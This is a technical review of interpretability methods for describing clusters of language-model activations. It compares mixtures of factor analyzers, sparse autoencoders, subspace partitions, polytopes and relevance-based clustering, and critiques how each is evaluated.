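These shares imply that about 39% of all neighbours matched. If matches were spread evenly and independently, 77% of regions would have at least one and only 6% would have all three. The matches are therefore bunched. Some regions belong to large groups with a common theme, such as emotions, while 39% of regions have no match among their three nearest neighbours. The judge rated all three neighbours in one answer, which could explain some of the bunching. A baseline would also make the result easier to interpret, since it isn't clear how often the same judge would find a common theme among regions picked at random.

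Training places the regions where they best fit the activations, so they have the same selection effect as k-means clusters, and their variance ratios need the same comparison with matched Gaussian data. The themes are separate evidence because they come from reading the texts, not from how tightly the activations cluster.

### How well a region describes an activation

If one centroid and ten directions capture most of an activation, the activation rebuilt from them should be close to the original. The table gives the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, along with the errors for existing sparse autoencoders and k-means, which rebuilds each activation as its nearest centroid.

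| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture, 1K | Mixture, 8K | Mixture, 32K | K-means, 1K | K-means, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.066 |

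The loadings clearly help, as k-means with the same number of centroids has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error. Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders have lower error in all settings, but in their own figures this isn't true for Llama's layer 8 or for the largest mixture at Gemma's layer 18. The Llama result is suspicious because even k-means has less than a third of the sparse autoencoder's error there, and replacing every activation with one of 1,000 fixed points shouldn't beat a large dictionary of directions. Perhaps that autoencoder expects activations on a different scale. Without that layer, the sparse autoencoders do better in most comparisons, though the largest mixtures come close.

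A mixture also poorly describes an activation unlike any in its training data. It still divides responsibility for that activation among the existing regions, so a region can have high responsibility without fitting well. The analyst has to check the error or the density as well.

### The interpretability comparison

Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of a typical mixture decomposition is interpretable, against 29% for sparse autoencoders. They took 50 activations for each method and wrote each rebuilt activation as a sum of parts $v_i$. For the mixture there are two parts, the centroid $\mu_k$ and the offset $W_k \hat{z}$. For a sparse autoencoder there is one part per active dictionary direction. The score is the share of total length that belongs to parts judged interpretable:

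$$\text{IF}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{interpretable}} \|v_i\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|}$$

The two methods were tested differently. For the mixture's offset, graduate students looked at the ten inputs with the nearest coordinates in the same region and the ten with the farthest. They counted the offset as interpretable if the input shared a clear concept with the near group that was absent or much weaker in the far group. For a sparse autoencoder, a language model judged whether a direction's one-line description from a public website was relevant to the input. Those descriptions are machine-written and often vague, so a direction could fail because of a bad description, whereas the offset was not tested against one.

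The formula also favours methods with few, long parts, and it does not penalise what a method fails to rebuild. K-means has only one part per activation, so it would score 1 whenever the nearest centroid had a recognisable theme, even though it has the largest errors among the mixtures and k-means fits.

A centroid can be long for reasons unrelated to its theme. For the horror review, the centroid has length 5 and the offset has length 1.92, so an interpretable centroid alone gives a score of 0.72. If every text's activation in the layer also had a fourth coordinate equal to 10, the centroid's length would rise to 11.2 and the score to 0.85, without anyone understanding the activation better. Many sparse autoencoders add a constant vector that would normally absorb such a component, but the sum for sparse autoencoders leaves it out.

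The comparison supports the more modest claim that a person can usually name the region an activation belongs to, while many active dictionary directions have no obvious connection with the input. A fair comparison could give both methods the same task. For example, a judge might see the inputs on which a part is strongest and pick out the original input from several similar ones. The score would have to penalize both methods for what they leave unexplained.

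### One set of subspaces for all clusters

A mixture learns each region's directions separately. If formality varies within a thousand regions, the mixture has to learn a direction for it in each one, and nothing links those directions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the whole activation space into one set of perpendicular subspaces that applies to every input.

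Many properties of an input exclude each other. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". They argue that a network can therefore put mutually exclusive properties in one subspace, where they never interfere because only one occurs at a time, and keep properties that occur together in perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace would then work like a variable that takes one value per input.

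To find the subspaces, neighbour distance minimization rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and cuts the rotated numbers into blocks. It then adjusts $Q$ to bring each activation close to its nearest neighbour within every block:

$$\min_{Q} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\|(Qh_n)^{(s)} - (Qh_{n^*})^{(s)}\big\|$$

Here $(Qh_n)^{(s)}$ is block $s$ of the rotated activation, and $n^*$ is the activation nearest to $n$ in that block.

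An example with four activations shows why this works. Suppose the first two numbers represent a choice between two words, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the third represents an independent property that is 0 or 1. The activations are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the first two numbers form one block and the third forms another, each activation has an exact match in both blocks, and the objective is 0. If the first and third numbers form one block instead, each of their four combinations occurs only once, so the nearest neighbour in that block is 1 away and the objective rises to 1.

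A separate procedure sets the sizes of the blocks. Huang and Hahn start with small equal blocks and estimate the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the position in one block reduces uncertainty about the position in another. They merge blocks whose mutual information, adjusted for size, exceeds a threshold. They tested the method on an artificial model that stored 40 properties, in two exclusive groups, in 12 dimensions. It recovered the two groups almost perfectly as separate six-dimensional subspaces.

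In at least some layers of GPT-2 Small, the method divided the activation space into interpretable subspaces. For one occurrence of the word "a", the inputs most similar to it in one subspace all had "a" as the current word. The most similar inputs in a second subspace had the same preceding word, those in a third were at about the same place in the text, and those in a fourth were on the same topic, licences and permission.

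Huang and Hahn also tested the partition on five pieces of information that earlier work had located in GPT-2's computations. For each, they replaced one subspace of the activation at a time with its value from a different input and measured the change in the output. If one subspace carries the information, nearly all of the effect should come from it. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly across the subspaces and near 1 when it is concentrated in a few.

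| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder directions | 0.56 |
| PCA, best of two orderings | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The clustered autoencoder directions did better on two of the five tests, at 0.73 against 0.63 and 0.74 against 0.50, when scores were not adjusted for the subspaces' size or variance. The 0.71 average comes from the settings that scored best on these tests, so it is probably a little optimistic. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, replacing one subspace disrupted answers that relied on facts learned in training, and replacing another disrupted answers copied from the prompt. This is some evidence that the partition isn't peculiar to GPT-2.

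For a given cluster, such a partition offers a natural way to describe what the members share. With $P_s$ for the projection onto subspace $s$, the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_s C)}{\mathrm{tr}(P_s B)}$$

compares the cluster's variance with the background variance in the whole subspace. A cluster of film reviews might have a low ratio in the topic subspace and a ratio near 1 in the subspaces for the current word and position. But the smallest subspaces in the published partitions have 32 dimensions, so a single shared direction can get lost. If the members agree exactly along one of 32 equally variable directions and vary normally along the others, the ratio is 31/32, or 0.97. The method also requires the subspaces to be perpendicular, and some of the small ones had no clear interpretation.

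### Regions as sums of convex shapes

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes a structure that also treats properties as separate variables but gives each a bounded shape. Its Minkowski representation hypothesis starts from a large set of archetypes, which are points in activation space, sorted into groups called tiles. An activation draws on a few tiles and takes a weighted average of the archetypes in each:

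$$h = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in tile $i$, and $S$ is the set of active tiles. The weighted averages of a tile's archetypes fill their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum. The Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle. An image patch of a brown rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a tile of animals with a point near "brown" in a tile of colours.

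Under this hypothesis, a cluster of rabbit patches has a nearly fixed contribution from the animal tile, while its other contributions vary. The cluster shares a direction if, within each of the other tiles, all the archetypes have the same position along that direction. There may be no such direction if the other tiles together vary in every dimension. The hypothesis differs most from a mixture in how it represents combinations of properties. Three properties with 20 values each give 8,000 combinations, and a mixture could need a region for each, whereas the sum would need only 60 archetypes.

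*Into the Rabbit Hull* supports the hypothesis with an argument about attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, so the output always lies in their convex hull. A layer adds its heads' outputs, so the result is a sum of points, one from each head's hull. The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of archetypes serves all images, because the value vectors and their hulls change with the image. Lying inside some convex hull is also a weak property, since any finite set of points lies inside one.

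The proof that a head's outputs fill the whole hull requires that the attention scores can take any pattern. The model under study, a version of DINOv2 with 261 tokens per image, doesn't meet this condition, because its heads use queries of 64 numbers, which can't produce every pattern of 261 scores. The proof therefore doesn't apply to this model, though the outputs might still fill the hull for some other reason.

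Within a single image, a few principal components explain most of the variation among patch activations, and the activations change smoothly between neighbouring patches. Position in the image accounts for only part of this. By the last layers, information about position has shrunk to two dimensions, and the smoothness remains after those are removed. The pattern could come from mixtures of archetypes, as the hypothesis proposes, but also from curved surfaces or several overlapping Gaussian regions.

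The archetypes, like the loadings, are not uniquely determined. If two tiles are always active together, shifting all the archetypes in one by some vector and all those in the other by its opposite leaves every activation unchanged, so the data can determine each tile's shape but not its position. Mixtures of factor analyzers can produce activations outside the convex hull of their centroids, although *Into the Rabbit Hull* lists them among methods that keep activations within the convex hull of a dictionary. The responsibilities are positive and sum to 1, so the weighted average of the centroids stays inside the hull, but the offsets $W_k z$ can be of any size and take an activation outside it.

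### One rank for every region

Both the mixture and the 2023 method require choosing how many directions of variation each group gets. Shafran and colleagues use ten for every group as a practical compromise, while in the 2023 method the number varied by group and averaged 44. These figures don't conflict, since they come from different networks and different rules, but they show how much the number depends on the method.

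Measurements of local intrinsic dimension address the question more directly. This is the number of coordinates needed to describe how the data vary near a given point. *Less is More* (2025) estimates it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data have $d$ dimensions and roughly constant density at that scale, then

$$\Pr\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}$$

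On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest about half the time. In ten dimensions, this happens about once in 1,024 cases. Fitting the formula to the activations around a point gives an estimate of $d$ for that neighbourhood.

The study applied this to 60,000 token activations from the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, using the 128 nearest neighbours of each. The estimates varied widely from token to token, and this held across models and datasets. After fine-tuning on a set of dialogues, the average estimate for held-out dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations, while the averages for Wikipedia and Reddit changed by 0.1 or less. A single rank is therefore unlikely to suit all regions of a layer, and a rank that suits a model before fine-tuning may not suit it afterwards.

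Setting the rank too high does limited harm, because the surplus loadings mostly fit noise, but setting it too low is worse for finding shared directions. If a region varies in 30 directions and the model allows ten, the other 20 end up in the noise or force the fit to split the region. An analyst who treats every direction perpendicular to $W_k$ as a candidate shared direction would then include 20 along which the members differ. Computing the variance ratio from the region's actual activations guards against this, since those 20 directions would have high ratios.

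The rank may need to be higher than the intrinsic dimension. A circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week, has an intrinsic dimension of one, but a flat subspace needs two dimensions to contain it. Noise can also push the estimates up, and very short vectors distort them, as Quemy found for token embeddings. The estimates depend on scale too. A neighbourhood of 128 activations out of 60,000 holds about 0.2% of the data, while an average region in a mixture of 32,000 holds about 0.003%. A more direct way to set the rank is to fit each region with several values and keep the one that gives held-out activations the highest likelihood.

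## Clusters described by the sparse features their members share

The directions in a subspace fitted to a cluster have no labels, so the analyst has to look through example inputs and guess what each one represents. This is hard when the individual directions are partly arbitrary. A sparse autoencoder removes some of this work. It uses the same dictionary of features for every input, so a language model can label each feature once, in advance. The analyst can then describe a cluster by finding the labelled features that are active in most of its members and in few other inputs.

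For example, the toy layer could have a dictionary of four directions: films (1, 0, 0), comedy (0, −1, 0), suspense (0, 1, 0) and formal prose (0, 0, 1). Each direction's weight is the activation's position along it, or zero if that position is negative.

| Text | Films | Comedy | Suspense | Formal prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slapstick comedy | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Romantic comedy | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
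| Thriller | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Horror film | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Court ruling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All four reviews have the film feature, and the court ruling doesn't. PCA treats genre as one direction of variation, but here it takes two features because weights can't be negative. The reviews' shared informality appears only as the absence of a feature from all four.

### Counting active features

Let $p$ be the share of a cluster's members in which a feature is active, and $q$ the share of background inputs. The simplest score is the difference $p - q$. The variance ratio for the same feature, treated as 1 when active and 0 otherwise, is

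$$\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

This ratio works badly for on/off features. A feature that is active in 95% of members and 5% of the background has a ratio of exactly 1, although it describes the cluster very well. A feature that no member has gets a ratio of 0, and a large dictionary contains thousands of those for any cluster. The difference in frequency handles both cases correctly, but it ignores the size of the weights. If a feature has a weight of 1 in some members and 20 in others, it is active in all of them, but the members differ widely along its direction. To show that the members share a feature's direction, the analyst also has to compute the variance ratio of their positions along it.

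Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a toolkit for analysing collections of text based on this kind of count. They run every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and apply a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 directions to its activations at layer 50. For each feature they keep the highest weight on any token, so a text of any length gets one list of weights. Language models labelled each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

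They tested the count on groups with a known difference, such as descriptions of films in one genre and 500 random descriptions of other films. GPT-5 compared the genre with the labels of the five features that differed most in frequency, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.75 for genres, and 0.80 in a similar test on chatbot answers rewritten in 13 different tones. The top feature for action films had a label about action plots and dramatic confrontations. The label for musicals was about developing a creative scenario, which would not help anyone recognise the genre. When GPT-5 instead read both groups of texts and described the main difference directly, its descriptions scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The features are informative, but they aren't clearly better than asking a strong language model to compare the texts.

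Text length can distort these counts, because a feature counts as active in a text if it is active on even one token. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, independently from token to token, will appear in about 10% of ten-token texts and 63% of hundred-token texts. A cluster of long texts would then seem to share many features, so the background should consist of texts of similar length.

### Clustering texts by their features

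The toolkit can also find the clusters. It reduces each text to the set of its active features and compares two sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two comedies in the table have the same active set, so their similarity is 1. The slapstick comedy and the thriller share one feature out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. Every review has a similarity of 0 with the court ruling. Spectral clustering then divides the texts into groups whose members have high similarity to each other, as in the subspace method of Vielhaben and colleagues.

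Jaccard similarity sensibly ignores features that both texts lack, since any two texts lack nearly all features. However, features that every text has still raise it. Two texts with ten features each and none in common have a similarity of 0, but if every text also had the same ten extra features, their similarity would be 10/30. A coordinate that is constant across inputs raises cosine similarity in the same way. Near-universal features are therefore worth removing before computing the similarity.

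Jaccard similarity doesn't split into one contribution per feature, because every active feature can affect the denominator. The number of features on which two texts differ does split this way, and it equals the squared distance between their lists of ones and zeros. A feature that is active in a share $p$ of the members adds $2p(1-p)$ to the expected number of differences between two random draws from the cluster. For the film reviews, the film feature adds nothing, while comedy and suspense add 0.5 each.

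Jiang and colleagues describe clusters by comparing how often features occur in the texts inside and outside each one. For each cluster, they give a language model the five features whose frequencies differ most and the five texts most strongly linked to the rest of the cluster. The model then writes distinctive descriptions of all the clusters at once.

An analyst can also choose what the clusters should be about by keeping only features whose labels resemble a given phrase. Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. They could separate the paragraphs by each of these properties by choosing suitable features. Ordinary text embeddings mostly separated them by topic, even with instructions to use another property. If the analyst doesn't select features, the ones that cluster members share can be trivial. For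 example, clustering IMDb film descriptions with all the features produced groups such as descriptions that begin with "A" or "An".

### Sorting texts by the descriptions alone

Jiang and colleagues checked their descriptions by asking a language model to assign each text to a cluster using only those descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its original texts that the model puts back in it. In one experiment, they clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems, using the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". The table compares these clusters with clusters from an ordinary text embedding. The last column shows how tight each cluster is in the ordinary embedding, in standard deviations from random groups. Lower values mean tighter clusters.

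| Source | Cluster | Accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | Uses "first" and "then" | 0.75 | −2.4 |
| Sparse features | Uses "so" and "since" | 0.55 | −4.2 |
| Sparse features | Direct style | 0.73 | −4.3 |
| Ordinary embedding | Time, distance and speed | 0.42 | −16.0 |
| Ordinary embedding | Costs and purchases | 0.94 | −45.9 |
| Ordinary embedding | Counting objects | 0.98 | −22.4 |

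The sparse features average 0.68 and the ordinary embedding 0.78, compared with about 0.33 for assigning texts at random, so the descriptions based on features were somewhat less accurate. But the sparse features grouped the solutions by how people wrote them, which the ordinary embedding did not. Neither did an embedding that takes instructions, even when instructed to cluster by reasoning style. In the ordinary embedding, the style clusters are only slightly tighter than random groups. Whether these texts are close together therefore depends heavily on which features are counted, and a cluster found with 500 chosen features may be scattered in the full activation space.

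For each cluster, the accuracy measure counts the texts that the model correctly assigns to it but not those that the model wrongly assigns to it. If one description were so vague that the model assigned every text to it, that cluster would score 1 and all the others 0. The descriptions draw on both example texts and features, so a good score doesn't show that the features were responsible. A stricter test would be to write the descriptions from the features alone, using half of the texts, and then count both the missed and the wrongly assigned texts in the other half.

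Results on other collections were mixed. When Jiang and colleagues divided film descriptions into five clusters by how they present the characters, accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.71, with 0.20 expected by chance. With 50 clusters on chatbot prompts, chatbot answers and a general collection of text, the feature-based clusters were about as accurate as those from the ordinary embedding, but more variable. A cluster of prompts asking for the capital of a country scored 0. Its description is clear, so another cluster's description probably fitted the same prompts.

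The frequency differences are weak evidence that the clusters are real, because they are subject to the same selection effect as variance ratios in k-means clusters.

### Zeroing one feature at a time

A feature can be common in a cluster but contribute little to how close the cluster's members are. Molinari and colleagues measured this contribution by removing features and recording how the distances changed. Their inputs were company descriptions from 27,888 annual reports filed in the United States between 1996 and 2020. They ran each description through Llama 3.1 8B, applied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features at layer 30, and summed each feature's weights over all tokens. They then used PCA to reduce each list of sums to 4,000 numbers, which kept about 90% of the variance.

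Molinari and colleagues clustered the companies separately for each year. They connected all the companies with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every company with the smallest total cosine distance, then cut the links longer than a threshold to leave separate clusters. Two companies can therefore share a cluster because a chain of similar companies connects them, even if the two are quite different. They chose the threshold that made the stock returns of companies in the same cluster most correlated. The average correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.23 for official industry codes and 0.16 for all companies together, so the clusters reflect something about the businesses.

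Write $D(g_i, g_j)$ for the cosine distance between companies $i$ and $j$, and $g_i^{z}$ for company $i$'s vector after setting feature $z$ to zero before the PCA. The impact of feature $z$ on a cluster is

$$\text{imp}(z) = \sum_{i,j} \left| D(g_i, g_j) - D(g_i^{z}, g_j^{z}) \right|$$

The explanation of the cluster is the smallest set of features whose impacts add up to at least half of the total. To find it, one adds features from highest impact to lowest until their sum reaches that threshold.

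Molinari and colleagues did this for 300 clusters and a sample of 1,000 features. The median cluster needed 5% of the features, or 1% in a version of the clustering that chose a new threshold every year from the previous five years. They don't specify whether these are percentages of the sample or of the whole dictionary. Five percent of the sample is 50 features, which a person could read through, but 5% of the whole dictionary is over 6,500.

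To test whether the features were interpretable, the language model Gemini 2 Flash was given the task of explaining each one and then predicting from the explanation where the feature would be active in new sentences. Its predictions were right 62% of the time for the average feature, compared with 51% for random explanations. For the 1% of features that were important in the most clusters, they were right 80% of the time, or 77% with the yearly threshold. The average feature's explanation is therefore only slightly better than chance, while the most widely used features are fairly easy to interpret. But a feature that is important in many clusters is unlikely to explain what is distinctive about any one of them.

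### Features that push members apart

The impact score sums absolute changes, so a feature that makes members less similar counts as much as one that makes them more similar. If a review of a comedy has weights of 2 for films and 3 for comedy, and a review of a thriller has weights of 2 for films and 3 for suspense, the cosine distance between them is 0.69 without the PCA step.

| Feature set to zero | New distance | Change | Absolute change |
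|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1.00 | +0.31 | 0.31 |
| Comedy | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Suspense | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The two reviews share only the film feature, which accounts for 38% of the total absolute change. The smallest set of features that makes up at least half of the change therefore also includes comedy or suspense, each of which makes the reviews less alike.

A signed score solves this problem. With $P$ for the set of pairs in the cluster, it is

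$$\text{pull}(z) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \left[ D(g_i^{z}, g_j^{z}) - D(g_i, g_j) \right]$$

The average change across pairs of members is positive if the members would be further apart without the feature. A feature that half of the members have may pull some pairs together and push others apart, so an analyst should also report the positive and negative changes separately. Subtracting the same average for random pairs of companies would then largely cancel out features that make all annual reports similar, such as standard legal wording, and leave the features specific to the cluster.

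Zero may not be a neutral value to substitute, either, because PCA normally subtracts the mean. If a feature averages 1 across all reports and equals 2 in every member of a cluster, the members are 1 above the mean, and zeroing the feature puts them 1 below it. If the PCA keeps all its components, the cosines within the cluster don't change, even though the members share an unusually high value. Setting the feature to its background mean would avoid this.

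The effects of removing features one at a time needn't add up to the effect of removing them together. If two features duplicate each other, removing either one may change little because the other still keeps the members close. Overlapping features have similar cross terms in squared distance. Checking that the members move apart therefore requires zeroing the whole chosen set at once.

### Active sets as regions

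An active set also corresponds to a region of activation space. In a ReLU sparse autoencoder, feature $a$ is active when $e_a \cdot h + b_a > 0$, where $e_a$ is its row of the encoder. This condition holds on one side of a flat boundary. The activations with active set $S$ are on the positive side of the boundary for every feature in $S$ and on the other side for every remaining feature. They therefore form a convex region with flat faces. Within this region, the autoencoder's output is

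$$\hat{h} = D_S (E_S h + b_S)$$

where $D_S$ contains the dictionary directions in $S$, and $E_S$ and $b_S$ contain the matching parts of the encoder. This is an affine function, a linear map plus a constant. The formula changes only when $h$ crosses into another region.

In the toy dictionary, both comedies are in the region with a positive film coordinate, a negative genre coordinate and a formality coordinate of zero or less. The point (0.1, −100, −7) is in the same region but far from both. Points in one region have the same active features, but the strengths of those features can differ, so the points needn't form a cluster. The comedies and the thrillers are close together but in different regions. A real cluster usually covers many regions, whose active sets share a core of features. In a ReLU autoencoder, the activations for which every core feature is active also form a convex region,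 since each feature adds one flat boundary. Xiong uses the same kind of region for concepts with several attributes.

These regions contain activations of single tokens. The toolkit pools features over a whole text, so a text's active set combines the active sets of all its tokens and doesn't correspond to any one region.

Autoencoders that keep the $K$ features with the highest scores divide the space differently. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show that each feature in such an autoencoder has a centre, $e_a$, and a handicap, $\alpha_a = 2b_a + \|e_a\|^2$. Expanding the square gives

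$$\|h - e_a\|^2 - \alpha_a = \|h\|^2 - 2(e_a \cdot h + b_a)$$

The first term on the right is the same for all features, so the features with the highest scores are those with the smallest adjusted distances. K-means assigns an activation to its nearest centroid, and these autoencoders assign it to its $K$ nearest centres after adjusting for the handicaps.

Activations with the same complete active set still form a convex region, but those that share one particular feature may not. Suppose $K = 2$ and three features have scores of 0, $1 + x$ and $1 - x$ at position $x$ on a line. The feature with score 0 is among the top two when $x$ is above 1 or below −1, but not in between. Two inputs can therefore share this feature even if some activations between them lack it.

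### K-means with local PCA

An autoencoder could use completely different directions in each region, instead of drawing on one dictionary. Budd and colleagues work out the most accurate version. Divide the activations into $k$ regions, allow an affine function of rank $K_i$ in region $i$, and charge a penalty $\lambda$ for each direction used on each activation. The best function in region $i$ is then

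$$G(h) = \mu_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i} \big(\xi_{i\ell} \cdot (h - \mu_i)\big)\, \xi_{i\ell}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the region's centroid and the vectors $\xi_{i\ell}$ are its leading principal components.

This follows from a standard property of PCA: the leading components capture more of the variance around the mean than any other set of the same size. Each component reduces the average squared error by the variance along it and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the best choice is to keep exactly those with a variance above $\lambda$, and the number kept can vary by region. The regions must minimise the remaining error plus the penalties, which resembles k-means but also accounts for each cluster's shape.

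The result has the same form as the mixtures of factor analyzers that Shafran and colleagues fitted. Budd and colleagues point out that this form is harder to interpret because a coordinate in one region is unrelated to the same coordinate in another. A sparse autoencoder gives up some accuracy so that a feature can keep the same meaning in every region. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters in the plane, the sparse autoencoder had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one principal component per cluster, as the theory predicts.

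The theorem is correct but has limited practical consequences, because it compares autoencoders that use the same regions. The autoencoder in the company study keeps 128 of 131,072 features, which allows about $10^{439}$ different active sets. With that many regions, nearly every activation could have its own, and the optimal autoencoder would trivially achieve zero error by storing each activation as a centroid. A mixture with 32,000 regions is much more restricted and could well be less accurate than a sparse autoencoder, as it was in most of Shafran and colleagues' comparisons.

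### The same idea for neurons

Researchers described networks in terms of such regions before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) group activations by the states of the network's own neurons. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, so they record the states of all the neurons in a series of layers as a list of ones and zeros. All activations with the same list lie in one polytope, a convex region with flat faces, and the rest of those layers acts on that polytope as a single affine function. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one neuron, so the network usually treats them similarly.

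These regions show how the network itself processes an activation, whereas the regions of a sparse autoencoder depend on a separate model trained afterwards. However, neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so their states are much harder to name than sparse features.

Black and colleagues clustered activations from an image classifier and from the language model GPT-2 Small, and most of the clusters had one recognisable meaning. They then clustered GPT-2's inputs using only the on/off lists, measuring distance by the number of neurons on which two inputs differ, and again found meaningful groups. One contained "http" and "https", and another contained different terms for the patients in medical trials. Some of the clusters can therefore be recovered just from which neurons are active. However, GPT-2's neurons switch on gradually, so its polytopes are only approximate.

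If the boundaries between polytopes reflect meaning, more of them should lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries by counting the neurons that changed state between two activations and dividing by the distance between them. In the trained classifier, the density was slightly but reliably higher between images of different classes. This difference grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.

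Another prediction by Black and colleagues held only in part. They expected that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where polytope boundaries were dense. The boundaries were densest about halfway to the origin, but the class also changed far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. They also found that directions from a standard factorisation method mostly had a single meaning across many polytopes, which supports the simpler view that features are directions. They say they aren't sure that polytopes are worth the extra complexity.

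### Clusters of reasons

A feature can be active in every member of a cluster without affecting the network's output. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore cluster inputs by how much each feature contributes to the output, which they call its relevance. The simplest formula for the relevance of feature $c$ to class $k$ is

$$\nu_c = h_c\, \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial h_c}$$

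where $\ell_k$ is the score for the class. Their preferred method passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, as Kauffmann and colleagues do to explain k-means clusters. The features in this study are single neurons, but the same calculation works for the weights of a sparse autoencoder.

For each class, one method fits a Gaussian mixture to the feature relevances of the training images. The mean of each Gaussian is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at that class. One prototype corresponds to flamingos standing in water. Subtracting a prototype from a new image's relevances shows which features the network relied on more or less than usual. For one picture of a flamingo, the network relied more on water and less on the colour red than usual.

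The method revealed that the network classified some images correctly for poor reasons. The most relevant feature in the prototype for "carton" was a Chinese watermark that covered many of the training images. One group of outliers consisted of cartons with cats inside, and the network used cat features as evidence of a carton in these images. This group got its own prototype when the mixture had more components.

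Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances with plain activations on groups of eight related animal classes from ImageNet, using three image classifiers. Each row below gives the range across the classifiers.

| Measure | Relevances | Mean activations |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images matched to the right class | 56–71% | 25–42% |
| Outlier detection (50 is chance) | 71–83 | 56–61 |
| Similarity of prototypes across subsets of the data | 91–96 | 93–99 |

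Relevances separate the classes much better, although the prototypes are slightly less stable. Some of this advantage may arise because relevances are always computed for a particular class. Suppose two images both have activations of (1, 1), and their classes have weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2). The images' relevances for their own classes are then (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are completely different even though the layer represents the images identically.

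Clustering relevances therefore groups inputs that receive the same output for similar reasons, even if their activations are far apart. As with any fitted mixture, finding what the members of a cluster share also requires comparing them with the background.

### Shared directions that a dictionary splits

All these methods can miss a shared direction if the dictionary has no single feature for it. A large dictionary may have separate features for comedies, thrillers, horror films and documentaries instead of one for films, which is called feature splitting. In a cluster of film reviews with equal numbers from each genre, each feature is active in only a quarter of the members, so none passes a test for features that most members have.

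The direction can still be there in activation space. Suppose each narrow feature has the direction

$$d_a = 0.8\, s + 0.6\, u_a$$

where $s$ is a common "film" direction and the $u_a$ are perpendicular to $s$ and to one another. If each review has one of these features active with a weight of 5, its rebuilt activation is $4s + 3u_a$. Every review has the value 4 along $s$, so the variance within the cluster is zero there, even though no feature is common to all the reviews. The Jaccard similarity of two reviews with different narrow features would be 0. An analyst can find such a direction by computing variance ratios on the activations themselves, as well as counting features.

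Jiang and colleagues suggest a related reason why their clusters of tweets didn't match the emotions that people had assigned to the tweets, whichever features they selected. If a dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, they argue, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness instead of separating sadness from surprise. They also list feature absorption as a weakness of sparse autoencoders, where a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature is active instead. A film feature might be active for every film review except those of horror films, so its frequency in a cluster would understate how many of the reviews are about films.

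Engels and colleagues explain why training should produce some of this splitting. Two dictionary directions are enough to span a two-dimensional feature such as the circle of weekdays, but nearly every weekday would need both. A dictionary with many directions around the circle can represent each day with fewer active features, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty. The directions closest to each other on the circle will have high cosine similarity, so they can be grouped back together.

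Their method links every pair of dictionary directions whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set as a group. The directions for Monday and Thursday may be quite different but still belong to the same group, because the directions for the days between them connect the two. They then rebuild the activations using only the features in one group and examine the result with PCA. In GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles for days and months.

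Two tests check whether a group needs two dimensions by trying to break it down. The first rotates the points and measures how much the position on one axis reveals about the position on the other. If some rotation makes the two independent, the group is two separate features. The second looks for a projection that puts many of the points close to zero, as would happen if the group mixed features that never occur together. Days, months and years were among the groups that were hardest to break down with either test.

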